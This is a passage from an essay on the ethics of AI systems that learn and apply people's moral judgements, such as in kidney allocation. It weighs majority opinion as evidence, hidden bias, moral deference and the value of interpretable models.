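Most of these experiments measured opinions or intentions. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured behaviour, and found that advice to be dishonest made participants more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest. This held for both AI and human advice. Rotterdam School of Management reports that, in research involving a member of the same team, telling people the advice came from AI did not change how they acted on it. If the same asymmetry holds in hospitals, a model could do more to encourage a surgeon's bad decision than to prevent one, though nobody has tested this.

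None of this evidence bears on whether the advice was right. In the laptop dilemma, the same language model argued for both options and moved people towards each, so if one option was better, it moved some participants towards the worse one.

### Majority opinion as evidence

The most basic objection to acting on learned judgements is that an act isn't right just because most people judge it right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree. Their proposal draws on ideal observer theory, which concerns what a fully informed, rational and impartial person would disapprove of. Some philosophers hold that this person's disapproval makes an act wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that it is fallible evidence that the act is wrong, much as a good doctor's diagnosis is evidence of a disease but doesn't cause it.

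Whether a majority's judgement is good evidence depends on how likely each person is to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Without an agreed list of right answers, researchers can't check which case they are in. They can only argue that informed, calm and impartial people are more likely to be right, and try to bring participants closer to that state. This argument is sensible, and it makes the correction in the sixth step essential. Without that correction, the model is evidence of what people think but only weak evidence of what is right.

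Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, who call their method "artificial improved democracy", also make a democratic argument. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and a hospital that ignores those values may lose public support. This argument could justify following a majority even when it is mistaken, just as people accept an election result they think unwise.

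However, a survey is a poor substitute for an election. Voters know what they are deciding, can hear opposing arguments beforehand, and can later vote out the people they elected. Survey participants may have none of these advantages, and a minority may have little influence on the combined model. The more researchers correct people's answers, the less those people can be said to have chosen the result. In Marshall's example, a court would be relying on an opinion that the public did not yet hold.

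The two arguments therefore favour different models, the corrected one as evidence of what is right and the uncorrected one as a way to represent the public. A hospital could reduce this tension by publishing the corrected rule, explaining each correction, and asking the public whether they accept the result.

### Prejudices that people share

Agreement is weaker evidence when people agree for the same bad reason. The 101 people in the example had to judge independently, but people who grew up with the same prejudice will make the same mistakes, and asking a larger number of them won't help. Delphi was trained on a large body of judgements and was still biased against poor and homeless people.

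The best reply is that people reject many of their own prejudices. If most participants say that race should not count, researchers can hide patients' race from the model, then compare how often it gives the kidney to Black and white patients who are otherwise alike. A remaining gap reveals an indirect bias, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would then correct. They think this is much easier in a model than in a person.

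Comparing patients who differ only in race can miss unfairness that enters through other features, much as career breaks can stand in for sex in hiring. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention patients who have been on the waiting list longer because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. If white patients more often have such doctors, a model that gives priority to longer waits will favour them, but an auditor who compares only patients with equal waiting times will find no racial gap.

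The reply also fails for prejudices that people endorse. If most participants thought that religion should affect who gets a kidney, the survey would list it as relevant, and the model would use it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that one could exclude such features on other grounds. That is the right response, but those grounds have to come from moral argument or law rather than from the survey. The method is therefore better at detecting when people depart from their society's standards than at finding faults in those standards.

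### Judgements made for people, not machines

A person who says that a doctor should choose the younger patient hasn't necessarily said that a program should. A doctor can notice an unusual case and answer to the family of the patient who wasn't chosen. A program may apply the same rule to thousands of patients, including some whose circumstances its designers didn't anticipate. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that many people are horrified by the thought of an AI choosing which patients will live, but are much less troubled by AI that diagnoses diseases.

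Some evidence suggests that people judge human and AI advice differently. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to make more utilitarian decisions, which aim at the best overall outcome, but trust it less when it does. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes research in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they were only bystanders.

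These findings are about trust, however, and a person can distrust a program but still think it should choose the same patient as a doctor. Boerstler and colleagues asked which patient *should* get the kidney, without mentioning who would decide. Researchers could test the objection directly by showing the same pairs of patients to two groups, asking one which patient a doctor should choose and the other which patient a program should choose, and comparing the weights. If the weights matched, this part of the objection would be much weaker.

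Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that the doctor still decides and the AI only helps. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed also wanted substantial human oversight. Leaving the decision to a human works for the surgeon, but not for a self-driving car that must act within a second, or a kidney exchange that searches more combinations than anyone could review. And because people often move towards advice they claim not to trust, the AI may influence the decision even when a human is formally in charge.

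### Deferring and understanding

Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so seems to be missing something, even if the belief is true. Landes and colleagues summarise philosophical criticisms of this kind of *moral deference*. Critics argue that it limits a person's moral growth, is inauthentic, and deprives the community of that person's contribution. Others worry about deskilling, where people who stop making moral judgements get worse at it.

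Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that these dangers are overblown, can be minimised, and matter less than the mistakes a moral AI could prevent. They compare a moral AI to GPS, which drivers trust because they know they might get lost. However, they don't measure either the loss of skill or the reduction in mistakes. The comparison is also limited, because a driver finds out at the end of the journey whether the route was right, while the surgeon never gets such confirmation. The driver doesn't need to understand the route either, but the surgeon may have to explain her decision to the patient who didn't get the kidney, and that patient shouldn't have to accept "the model predicted it" as an explanation.

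A better reply is that the surgeon should use the model only as a consistency check. She decides first and then compares her decision with the model's prediction. Since the model is trained on her own choices, when she gets a warning she reconsiders in light of her own earlier judgement instead of adopting someone else's. She still has to work out which of the two judgements is better, and doing so gives her practice in moral reasoning.

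This would help, but it isn't a complete safeguard. In their second and third experiments, Landes and colleagues also asked people for their own judgement first, and many still changed it after reading the advice. Another problem is that if the surgeon often gives in to warnings and the hospital then retrains the model on her decisions, the model will increasingly reproduce its own earlier output. To avoid this, the hospital could train the model only on judgements she made without help.

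Consistency can also be a fault. Maier and colleagues found that people changed how they made moral decisions after seeing how earlier ones turned out. A surgeon who has learned from a bad outcome may get more warnings because her judgement has improved, and heeding them would undo what she learned.

### What a readable model adds

A warning from an opaque model shows the surgeon only that she would normally have chosen the other patient. If she can read the model, she can also see that the difference comes mostly from that patient's two dependents, and check whether that reason applies. Perhaps the dependents are adult children who no longer need much help, and the model has no feature for their age. In that case, she would be right to ignore the warning, and the hospital would know to add the dependents' ages to the model.

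Readable models can also help people understand their disagreements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that a doctor might want to know how many colleagues would decide differently, and why. If the models show that two surgeons differ mainly over patients' past drinking, the surgeons can discuss whether it affects recovery and whether patients are to blame for it. Learning that past drinking doesn't affect recovery might end the disagreement. If it doesn't, the surgeons at least know that they disagree about blame.

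A weight of 0.6 on dependents describes how the surgeon has chosen, but it doesn't show that parents deserve priority. A childless patient could accept that the weight is accurate and still object that it treats her life as less worth saving. The hospital would have to answer her with an argument, such as one about the harm to children who lose a parent, even if every surgeon and survey participant gave dependents the same weight.

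The weights are useful only if somebody examines them critically, and the experiments on advice suggest that people rarely do this once a recommendation seems reasonable. A surgeon who has only minutes to decide is especially unlikely to examine them. An ethics committee that reads the weights before the hospital uses the model, and gives patients time to object, has a better chance of catching a bad reason.
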